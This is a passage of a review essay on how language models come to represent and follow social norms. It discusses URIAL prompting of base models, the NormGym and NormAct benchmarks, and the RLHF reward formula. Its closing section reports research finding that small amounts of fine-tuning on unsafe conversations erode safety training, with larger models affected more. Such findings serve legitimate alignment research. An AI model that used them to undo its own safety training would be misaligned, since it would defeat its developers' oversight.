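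Sivaprasad and colleagues also gave GPT-4 short descriptions of members of eight categories, such as a high-school teacher who basically knows her material but is boring to listen to. GPT-4 rated how average, how ideal and how prototypical each one was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototypicality rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal. The choice of questions may explain part of this difference, since the prototypicality rating included a question about whether the description was a "good example" of the category, which could invite a judgement of quality.

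GPT-4's ideals were stricter than people's. It gave zero as the ideal for 19 of the everyday concepts, compared with one for people. For instance, people put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at 13.71%, and GPT-4 put it at zero. A model could learn this strictness from official advice, which rarely condones any underage drinking, or from raters who preferred proper answers.

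GPT-4 had been through preference training, so these experiments can't show which stage produced the shift. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) report the shift across a wider range of real-world domains. In their online summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), they give the total as 500 concepts and 15 models, and report that the shift increases with model size and with preference training or instruction tuning. This suggests that post-training contributes to the shift, but doesn't establish how large the shift is in a base model. They acknowledge that they have separated the possible sources "only coarsely".

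The expectation account could explain at least some shift towards an ideal in a base model. People's spontaneous answers shift this way, so a model that predicts what people write should sometimes do the same. Reporting bias would often have the opposite effect, since writers are more likely to mention someone who watched television for fourteen hours than someone who watched for two. Because the two effects can partly cancel, an answer close to the true average does not prove that a model is unaffected by them.

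### Varying the two expectations separately

In Bicchieri's definition, a person's willingness to conform depends on two beliefs, one about what others do and one about what others expect, so a test can vary them independently. A researcher could write four descriptions of the same reading room. Most readers silence their phones in two descriptions, and few do in the other two. Within each pair, most readers think people ought to silence their phones in one description, and few think so in the other. The researcher then measures the probability the language model assigns to a newcomer silencing her phone.

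The table gives invented results for three simple kinds of learner.

| Others silence their phones | Others think one ought to | Follows what is common | Follows what others approve of | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Most | Few | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Few | Most | 40% | 90% | 40% |
| Few | Few | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A model with a fixed habit of silencing phones would score the same in all four rows. Bicchieri's definition predicts the last column, where learning that most readers approve raises the probability by 50 percentage points if most of them also comply, and doesn't change it if few do. In the two columns before it, the effect of one belief doesn't depend on the other. Real results would be less tidy, and people might not fit the last column either, since players in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator game followed what others had done when it conflicted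 with what others approved of.

The researcher should also ask for a prediction and a judgement separately. If few readers silence their phones but most think they should, a model that distinguishes what is common from what is approved should predict that the next phone will ring and still judge this rude. With a base model, she could begin a story with the description and compare the probabilities of different endings, then of different comments by another reader on what happened. A base model that passed would have learned from text alone to use information about what people do differently from information about what they approve of, though it could still be wrong about how common or how approved a behaviour is in real libraries.

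The glubbing experiment covers about half of this test. It kept the distribution of behaviour fixed and changed what was desirable, and a second version used a distribution with two peaks. But the desirability came from medical advice and grades, and a person might follow a doctor's advice out of prudence, without caring what anyone else does or thinks. To test social norms, the prompt would have to include what other glubbers think one ought to do. Rai and colleagues asked about "would" and "should" separately, but they didn't test whether the answers changed when the models were told that observers usually intervene, or that people disapprove of intervening.

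The same four kinds of case could help researchers study a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations. If the probe can separate approved acts from disapproved ones, some direction in the activations correlates with approval. But approved acts are often also more common, so the probe may be detecting frequency instead.

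To check this, researchers could train the probe on common acts, such as thanking a bus driver or looking at one's phone during dinner, and test it on rare ones, such as donating a kidney to a stranger or stealing from a collection plate. A probe that detected only frequency would score the two rare acts alike. If the probe separated them in a base model, that would be evidence that prediction had produced a representation of approval. The researchers would then have to alter the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's judgements changed, because a model may contain information that it doesn't use.

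### Regularities and rules

Even if a base model passed all of these tests, a philosopher could still object that its output shows a regularity, which is not the same as a rule. A tide that comes in late has not made a mistake, but someone who lets her phone ring in a silent reading room has. Past behaviour also fits many rules at once. Readers who have always silenced their phones have complied with both "silence your phone" and "silence your phone until the end of next year", and we can't tell from their record which rule they follow.

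The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954) that following a rule can't always mean having it in mind and acting on it. To act on a rule, a person must understand the words that state it. If understanding those words meant acting on further rules, she would have to understand the words of those rules first, and nobody could ever begin to learn a language.

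Sellars therefore described pattern-governed behaviour, which lies between behaviour that merely happens to fit a pattern and behaviour by someone who intends to follow one. His example is the dance of a bee that has returned from a field of clover. The bee doesn't intend to follow a pattern, but its turns aren't accidental either. It makes them because the dance as a whole helped earlier bees find food, and natural selection preserved it.

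A base model fits this category in one respect. It can continue the story with an apology after the phone rings without representing any rule, but the apology is no coincidence, because writers described many such apologies and training adjusted the weights to reproduce the pattern.

Pretraining is a poorer fit if the pattern is supposed to be the norm itself. It makes a rude answer more probable whenever a writer wrote one, just as it does for a polite answer. The model therefore follows the pattern of the text, which includes breaches of the norm as well as apologies and rebukes. People who follow the norms of a library correct the breaches and leave the apologies alone, but the next-token loss does not distinguish between them.

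Sellars's later account of how children learn language depends on this kind of selective correction. Adults who already know the rules encourage some of a child's responses and discourage others until the child speaks as one ought to. Preference training resembles this more closely than pretraining does, since raters reward some answers over others according to their own standards. His middle category, pattern-governed behaviour, therefore doesn't favour the expectation account over its rival, because reinforcement can produce it too. For Sellars, such training is only the start, and the child later learns to state the rules and correct other people. A base model can already write both the librarian's rebuke and the reader's apology, but nobody has corrected the model's own writing during pretraining.

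## Experiments in which the prompt supplies a norm or leaves it unstated

Researchers can also put the correction in the prompt by adding a rule, a reprimand or a description of strangers behaving well, then record what the model does next. The model's weights stay fixed during the test, so rewards can't reinforce its responses. If a base model starts to behave properly once the prompt shows what kind of situation it is in, pretraining must already have taught it most of what the behaviour requires.

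However, most of the models in these experiments had already gone through preference training, which may have both taught them the norms in question and trained them to act on whatever is in a prompt. A chat model might obey a sign on the library door because raters liked obedient answers.

### Turning a base model into an assistant

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had a chat model answer 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At every position in an answer, they gave the base version of the model the instruction and the chat model's answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, that token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. They called the remaining 7.8% shifted.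 Two models whose developers had used only imitation also had few shifted positions, so the count doesn't separate the effect of ratings from that of other post-training.

Lin and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly teaches a style. Many of the words that shifted most often are stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". But the list also includes "cannot", "sorry" and the beginning of "apologise", and a refusal can depend on one such word. If a user asks how to steal a phone in a reading room, the base model's most probable first words might be "Wait until", while the chat model starts with "I cannot". The two models may then agree on almost every later token, because the base model is continuing a refusal that the chat model began. The measured agreement did rise as the answers went on. Post-training could therefore determine how the model behaves while altering only a few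 tokens, as long as pretraining taught the model how to carry the behaviour out.

They then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a prompt called URIAL. It contains instructions to be helpful, polite, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions ask about renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the last comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. GPT-4 scored the replies to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of replies to 200 malicious ones.

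| Model and prompt | Safety | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, question only | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B base, URIAL | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B base, question only | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL with one example | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 70B base, URIAL | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 5.00 | 4.67 |

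The version with one example is the most informative because its only example was the one about renewable energy. The prompt told the 70-billion-parameter model to be harmless and said that it could decline, but it didn't show a refusal or say which requests were harmful. The model's safety score still rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The model must have learned from text which requests a responsible assistant would refuse and roughly how it would word the refusal. The choice of examples made little difference. When the researchers gave Mistral 7B three different ones, its average score went from 4.63 to 4.64, as we would expect if the examples mainly indicate what kind of document this is.

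The same models scored about 1.5 for safety without the prompt, so they were able to behave well but did not do so by default. This fits the mixed explanation, in which pretraining supplies the behaviours and post-training selects among them.

Preference training may still have affected the results indirectly. These base models date from 2023, so their pretraining text may include some chatbot answers. The researchers adapted the written instructions from the chat version of Llama 2 and styled the example answers after ChatGPT's. They also used ChatGPT to judge safety, and it might favour answers that sound like its own.

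In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench. In this benchmark, a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Model | Base version with URIAL | Developers' tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
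| Llama 3 70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt did almost as well as tuning for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, which were also in the original study, but much worse than tuning for Llama 3 70B and GPT-4. Much of the gap comes from the follow-up questions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first answers and 5.04 on follow-ups, perhaps because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. Adding a second turn to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44.

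Part of URIAL's success also came from the settings used to pick tokens rather than from the prompt. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with them. These settings are unlikely to explain the jump in safety, since Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token, with or without the prompt. The written instructions made no clear difference to Mistral's MT-Bench scores, whereas each added example improved its first answers. Neither study measured how the instructions alone affect safety.

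Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues also shifted the example answers by one place, so that each question was paired with the answer to a different question. Mistral's score fell from 6.99 to 5.04. With six examples, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, where 1 is the minimum. The base models followed the pattern in the prompt even when it was a bad one, as training on next-token prediction should make them do.

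The remaining gap between prompting and tuning should not be attributed to reward. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral on the same question-and-answer pairs they had been putting in the prompt, the two methods gave nearly identical first-answer scores up to about 50 pairs. Fine-tuning then pulled ahead, and with 4,000 pairs it came close to the developers' own tuned version through imitation alone, without any ratings. MT-Bench also covers tasks such as coding, so a low score on it is weak evidence about manners.

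### Four ways to convey a norm

The URIAL prompt states rules and gives examples of compliance. A prompt can also convey a norm through sanctions on the model or on someone else. For example, a prompt set in a reading room could include a sign requiring silent phones, or describe other readers silencing theirs. It could also describe a librarian scolding the model's character, or another reader, for a ringing phone.

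If the rule applies to everyone, both scoldings carry the same information about it. So if pretraining teaches what is expected, a model should learn as much about the rule from one scolding as from the other.

A newcomer can also learn a norm from compliance, without ever seeing a sanction, though this takes more work. Suppose a café has three doors and the newcomer knows that the regulars forbid exactly one of them. A single rebuke to someone leaving by the bottom door shows that it is the forbidden one. Two exits that nobody objects to, one through the left door and one through the right, show the same thing by ruling out the other two doors.

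### Finding a hidden rule in a community

NormGym, the benchmark with arbitrary rules and red Xs, lets researchers compare these sources of evidence. Six to ten agents share a grid. The newcomer has to reach one place, such as the counter, and then leave, while scripted agents pursue their own goals. Twelve of the 50 rules concern where an agent may go. Others prescribe when or how to move (only on even-numbered turns, for instance), how to queue, or who may use which seats and doors. The test episodes are designed so that the shortest route to the goal always breaks the rule.

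The table shows how often the newcomer completed its task without a violation, both in the café where it had learned the rule and in a place with a different layout.

| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, best of four smaller models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learner, better of two designs | 12.7% | 2.0% |
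| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when the prompt stated the rule, so it had more trouble finding the rule than following it. The human figure covers half of the rules and uses the best performance on each, so it shows that people can solve the tasks but doesn't measure how well they usually do.

The reinforcement learners were small networks that Li and colleagues trained from scratch, one for each rule. They had a million steps of practice, compared with 200 for the language models. Without penalties for violations and collisions, these networks completed nearly all of their tasks in the familiar café but mostly broke the rule. With penalties, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they only waited. Punishment mostly produced inaction in this case,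 though a better algorithm might do much better. Starting with knowledge from training evidently gives language models an advantage over learning from sanctions alone, though that training included reward.

To see how the language models used evidence, the researchers had each one state its belief about the rule at every step, and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the belief's accuracy. For the stronger models, accuracy rose quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although they kept breaking the rule and getting sanctioned. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after behaviour that nobody sanctioned.

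In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred at step 40 that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 moves that broke this nonexistent rule without being sanctioned, but kept the rule until step 96, when its own move was sanctioned. Its memory covered only the last ten steps, but that would still have included about 30 counterexamples at a time.

The models also inferred too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often inferred four or more, and the researchers classed 43% of its rules as spurious. For one queueing rule, it correctly described how to join and advance, but added an exit route and forbidden areas that nobody had enforced. This error resembles that of the children who see a norm in any deliberate action. However, when the researchers gave all the other agents a harmless habit, GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules they tried, so it wasn't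 simply copying the others.

These results are evidence against the claim that models learn norms by observation, because the models learned mostly from their own outcomes, as a reward learner would.

A defender of the expectation account can point to how the newcomer received its evidence. According to the appendix on the prompts, the text included a notice when the newcomer received a sanction, and the newcomer's memory kept a note of it. Sanctions on other agents seem to have reached it mainly as a red X in the picture, visible for one step. The model may therefore have overlooked sanctions that it would have taken into account if the text had described them. This does not explain its neglect of compliance, because the text did list the other agents' positions.

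The defender can also say that the experiment tests only in-context learning. A model could have learned a great deal about libraries in pretraining and still be poor at working out a new rule from 200 steps in a prompt. Familiar norms may also get in the way, since a model that knows how people normally queue may be slower to learn that here they queue in a zigzag. This reply is fair, but in making it the defender concedes that a model which knows many norms may be bad at following those of a community where nobody wrote them down.

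Li and colleagues then tried to train the skill in Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already been post-trained. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Some versions learned to pick a permissible action, and others learned to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule. Neither kind of training alone raised success in the full task much. Success started at 0.0% and rose to 2.0% with training on actions alone. A version that learned both reached 13.7%.

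The researchers describe this as learning to predict permissible actions, but they used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct answers, so the gain does not show what prediction can teach. The judging task, one of the training tasks, still gives the expectation account some support. Scripted agents had produced every episode in it, so every sanction in the history was against an agent other than the model. Training raised accuracy on unfamiliar rules from 53.4%, close to chance, to 79.9%. Models can apparently learn to use other agents' sanctions when asked directly for a verdict. But in the full task, the trained models still barely revised their beliefs after watching others.

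### Norms that nobody mentions

NormGym deliberately removes familiar norms, whereas *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on norms they almost certainly know. The benchmark has 550 scenes in a simulated world. A model receives a first-person view and an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road, and returns a list of actions. Other scenes involve queues, private rooms, dirty dishes and giving way to an elderly person. The model can always reach the goal either considerately or inconsiderately, and the instruction doesn't mention the norm.

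GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene. On average, they reached the goal in 67.4% of attempts and followed the norm in 24.7%. In the scenes about washing used dishes, they reached the goal in 64.7% of attempts and never followed the norm. A hint about the general category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance across all scenes to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

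The gap could arise because the models lacked the knowledge, did not recognize that it applied, or recognized that it applied but prioritized the goal. To narrow down the cause, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help.

| What the prompt added | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| The category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
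| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A description of the relevant objects and positions | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms retrieved from NormBank | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A cue written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description stated no norm and recommended no action, yet it raised compliance almost as much as the rule did. Gemini therefore already had the information about how to act around a queue or a closed door, and its errors came mostly from failing to connect that information with the picture. Five general norms retrieved from NormBank raised compliance only slightly, but nobody checked whether they were relevant to the scene.

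Besides supplying facts, the description may have helped by signaling that those facts mattered, since a person chose which ones to include. If somebody asks you to fetch a cup and mentions that it is on Anna's desk and that Anna is sitting there, you will probably guess that you should ask her. A fairer test would mix the relevant facts with a dozen irrelevant ones.

The errors changed as the hints became more explicit. A classifier found failures to recognise the norm in 47.3% of all attempts without a hint and in 12.5% when the prompt stated the rule. Failures to balance the goal and the norm rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. Some models that had overlooked the norm now followed it but abandoned the errand, or noticed it but carried on with the errand regardless.

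All three models had been through post-training, so *NormAct* can't show which stage caused the failure. Developers who reward a model for completing tasks may teach it to take the shortest route, in which case the reward would have suppressed what the model learned in pretraining. But pretraining could also cause the failure. Instructions for getting a cup seldom include waiting for Anna to finish her call, because writers leave out what they take for granted, and a model that continues such a list in the usual way would leave it out too. Researchers could compare these explanations by giving a base model the same scene twice, once as the start of a list of instructions for a robot and once as the start of a story about a considerate guest. If only the story's continuation includes waiting for Anna, the model has learned the norm but doesn't predict it in a list of instructions.

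The small model that wrote the cues in the table's last row learned by imitation, from pictures paired with descriptions of what was visible and which norm that suggested. The model identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. So training without rewards can teach a model to notice which norm a scene suggests, at least in simulated scenes like those it learned from.

### Conventions in groups of models

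Models can also create precedents for one another. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, simulated groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a name, without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions, including both choices and its score, but the prompt never mentioned that the agent belonged to a group.

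Agents initially chose different letters but eventually all used the same one. This took no more than about 15 rounds in three of the four models, and the same happened in groups of 200. The prompt asked the model to predict a player's next choice from the history of play, and the simulation counted the prediction as the agent's move. This is close to how Leibo and colleagues think people decide what to do, and it was enough to produce a shared convention that nobody had proposed.

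However, the prompt also listed the points. In a simpler game with only two names, agents who had matched in their first interaction repeated the name 99.4% of the time, and agents who had failed switched 97.3% of the time. Reinforcement, with the reward written into the prompt, would produce this pattern, but so would copying the last partner, who had used the same name in a match and the other name in a failure. These figures therefore don't show whether the agents followed the points or the precedent.

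Groups also came to favour one of two names, even though agents without any memory chose each about equally often. The preference appeared by an agent's third interaction. In a game with the names M and Q, an agent that had failed by choosing M and then by choosing Q went back to M 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Something the model had learned in training evidently affected how it responded to precedent, though the experiment doesn't show at which stage of training it was learned.

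Ashery and colleagues also overturned established conventions by adding agents that always used the other name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. Displacing the favoured name took a larger minority than displacing the other one. The agents therefore followed what others were currently doing rather than sticking to a name that had always worked, although they also lost points when they used the old name with the newcomers.

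Both players always wanted to match and neither cared which letter they used, so their interests never conflicted and the agents had no reason to disapprove of anyone. The letters are therefore conventions but not social norms in Bicchieri's sense. The experiment tests whether models form empirical expectations, but not whether they form normative ones.

The four models in the main experiments were all fine-tuned. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the chat or instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models. The researchers report that the results also hold in "non-fine-tuned LLMs", with details in their supplementary text. If so, groups can form conventions without any preference training. To find out whether they can do so without any reward, even a written one, researchers would have to run the game with base models and remove the points from the prompt, leaving only the record of who chose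 what.

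## Comparisons of the same model before and after preference training

Developers often release both the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model. Both started from the same weights, so if only the post-trained version refuses a request, post-training must have caused the refusal. The comparison alone can't show that ratings caused the difference, because post-training usually includes imitation too.

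### What ratings do to a model's probabilities

Preference training usually begins with a model that has already learned from example answers. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) describes the common version, in which developers collect prompts that might lead the model to give unhelpful, dishonest or harmful answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people compare them.

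The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these comparisons. It gives each answer a number r, and developers commonly assume that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. The reward model itself learns by predicting choices that other people made.

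Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model π to earn more reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀. It maximises

E[r(a)] − β KL(π‖π₀), with a sampled from π,

where β sets the price of drifting. Let Z be the sum of π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all answers. The same quantity can then be written as β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), where

π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

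The divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so the optimal model is π\*. The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well it fits new evidence and then rescales. The starting model supplies the prior, and the reward takes the place of the evidence. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) credits the formula to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

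Suppose the starting model uses greetings in the proportions it learned from text, and raters give the nod a reward of 1 and every other greeting a reward of 0.

| β | Handshake | Nod | Hug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 71% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 0.001% |

The same method can therefore adjust an expectation or nearly erase it. The handshake stays 14 times as likely as the hug at every β, because raters gave the two the same score and the formula preserves the ratio between responses with equal rewards.

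An act that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however much raters like it. Real networks give every token some probability, but an unlikely act needs a larger reward to become common. To become as likely as the handshake, the hug would need an extra reward of about 2.6β, and an act with a starting probability of one in a million would need about 13.5β. The algorithm also reinforces only answers that the model writes, so the rarer act may never come up to be reinforced. Pretraining therefore affects what a model can easily learn from ratings.

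Changing the proportions makes the model worse at predicting what people do. At β = 0.5, its average loss on the original greetings would rise from 0.75 to 1.20 nats, which is higher than if it gave each greeting a probability of one third. The expectation isn't necessarily lost, because anyone who knew the rewards and β could recover 70/25/5 by dividing each probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling.

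Some methods do without a separate reward model. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, describe how direct preference optimisation, or DPO, rearranges the formula for the optimum to give

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z

Log Z cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, as if it were its own reward model. Those answers may come from other models, and then the resulting behaviour isn't a reinforced response in the strict sense.

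### Why the answers become less varied

A reward difference of 1 means that raters chose the handshake over the nod in about 27% of comparisons. At β = 0.1, the trained model almost never produces the handshake, so its behaviour no longer reflects the minority's preference. Shapira and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2025), who call this "preference collapse" and show that preserving the spread of preferences would require a different penalty. This can happen even if no rater wants uniform answers, because raters judge only which answer is better in each comparison, not whether the range of answers is right.

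Shapira and colleagues also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that reinforcement learning from human feedback significantly reduces the variety of a model's output. They add that, according to more recent work, the standard method's target distribution can only have a single peak. This overstates the limit, because under the formula two greetings with equal rewards would keep their original proportions. But a reward model seldom gives two answers exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds relative to the other by about 22,000.

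A preference-trained model might therefore always end the story with the reader switching off her phone, even though it learned from text that some readers step outside to take the call. Asking the model how often readers step outside might reveal more about what it learned than counting the different endings it writes.

### Predicting people's choices in games

If preference training moves a model towards behaviour that raters approve of, the trained version should become worse at predicting people who bluff or take revenge. Shapira and colleagues tested this with 120 pairs of models from 23 families and 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The people were:

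- dividing a sum of money that lost value each round;
- deciding whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale, good or bad;
- haggling over a price;
- playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate, or of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both want to coordinate but prefer different options.

Their opponents were language models, though nobody told the players this for certain.

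For each decision, the researchers gave both versions of a model the rules and the history of play. They recorded the probability of "accept" relative to "reject", for example, and correlated these probabilities with what people did. They excluded pairs in which either version put too little probability on the permitted answers, and pairs in which neither version predicted people's decisions reasonably well. They also compared the versions on 2,416 games that people played only once and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted people's decisions better.

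| What people did | Base version predicted better | Post-trained version predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated dilemma and coordination games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within the longer games. The post-trained version won 61 to 32 in the opening round of bargaining but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

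The format of the prompt explains little of this. Base models still won about five times as often as they lost, whether both versions received plain text or both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. Telling the models to predict what a human would do, to be selfish or to be emotional didn't close the gap either. Post-training can't simply have erased what the models had learned about people, since the post-trained models did better on the one-shot games and lotteries.

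Shapira and colleagues attribute the results to a "normative bias" that models acquire in post-training. The bias helps prediction where people behave much as theory prescribes and hurts it where they retaliate, bluff or respond to a reputation. In the one-shot games, they compared people's choices and the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only her own. The correlation was 0.62 for people's choices, and it averaged 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'.

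However, a Nash equilibrium is a norm of rational play, which can conflict with raters' norms of good manners. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, and raters who value fairness would be unlikely to approve. A shift towards equilibrium therefore fits post-training that favours textbook answers better than it fits training in cooperation and kindness. Shapira and colleagues also mention this possibility, since textbooks discuss such games at length.

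The results for longer games may also have a simpler explanation. A player who has refused three offers will probably refuse the fourth, and base models are good at continuing a pattern in their prompt, even an unhelpful one. Post-training may have weakened that habit without teaching the models anything about approval. The researchers leave open which aspect of repeated play gives base models their advantage.

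These correlations also don't show that base models assign accurate probabilities, since a model that gave every accepted offer a probability of 51% and every rejected one 49% would score a perfect 1. The pairs aren't independent either, because models in a family share much of their training, and the Qwen family alone supplied 97 of the 235 valid comparisons in the longer games. Still, the base models' advantage is too large and consistent to dismiss, and it supports the view that pretraining teaches what people do, including things they wouldn't recommend.

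### Imitation changes opinions more than ratings do

Most of the post-trained models in that comparison had been through both imitation and preference training. Bhatia and colleagues separated the two by saving copies of their models throughout post-training. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and trained each on example conversations from either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. They asked each saved copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the cause in question, opposing it or staying neutral.

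On immigration, imitation training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the supportive share by 15 points and barely changed the neutral share. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the relevant training examples, which were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

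These models learned to stay neutral by predicting examples, without any reward. But the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as known for neutral, refusal-like replies. The models may therefore have picked up the effects of GPT-3.5's preference training from its answers, as may also happen with pretraining text that contains chatbot answers.

The researchers then trained the models on two popular sets of rated answers, using DPO, PPO and SimPO. PPO uses the reward model and drift penalty described above. SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it mostly stops adjusting once the chosen answer leads by a set margin. They conclude that this training changed expressed values minimally or not at all, but their figures vary by method. DPO raised support for action on climate change by 1 percentage point, while PPO raised it by 20 and SimPO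 by 27. The PPO and SimPO changes are larger than the 15-point change on immigration that the researchers attribute to imitation of Alpaca.

They suggest that preference training often had little effect because the chosen and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone and style. The formula predicts this, because training on ratings that favor neither supportive nor opposing answers doesn't change the ratio between them.

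To test the explanation, the researchers had a model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled the same side as preferred every time. When the supportive side was preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 percentage points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not change it. When the opposing side was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, since few of its earlier answers had opposed immigration. PPO changed the model more when the researchers lowered β, which sets the strength of the drift penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions if the ratings concern opinions and the drift penalty is weak enough.

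Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining out of their study, so it can't show how much of a base model's outlook survives later training. But the study makes the results in games harder to attribute to reward. Imitating polished answers could have made the post-trained models worse at predicting quarrelsome players before any training on ratings. Researchers could check this by testing the models on the same games after imitation training but before training on ratings.

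### How easily later training undoes the change

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a data compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it compactly. When the model is trained on a little new data, how well it compresses each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The pretraining dataset is far larger than the post-training one, so further training should weaken the effects of post-training far more than those of pretraining. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches further.

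However, the theorem describes a model that compresses all the collections together, whereas developers train on them one after another. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether real models behave as the theorem predicts.

In their first test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on example answers and saved a copy of each model at three points. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and later copies on earlier copies' answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when the later copy trained on the earlier copy's answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, the loss was 0.167 when the third copy trained on the first copy's answers and 0.235 when the first trained on the third's.

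They conclude that going back is easier, but the two directions used different answers as targets. An earlier copy's answers could have given a lower loss just because they were more predictable. Some differences were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

Their second test measured behaviour. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversations, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe conversations. The models with more positive training started better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse after the negative training. The deterioration then slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

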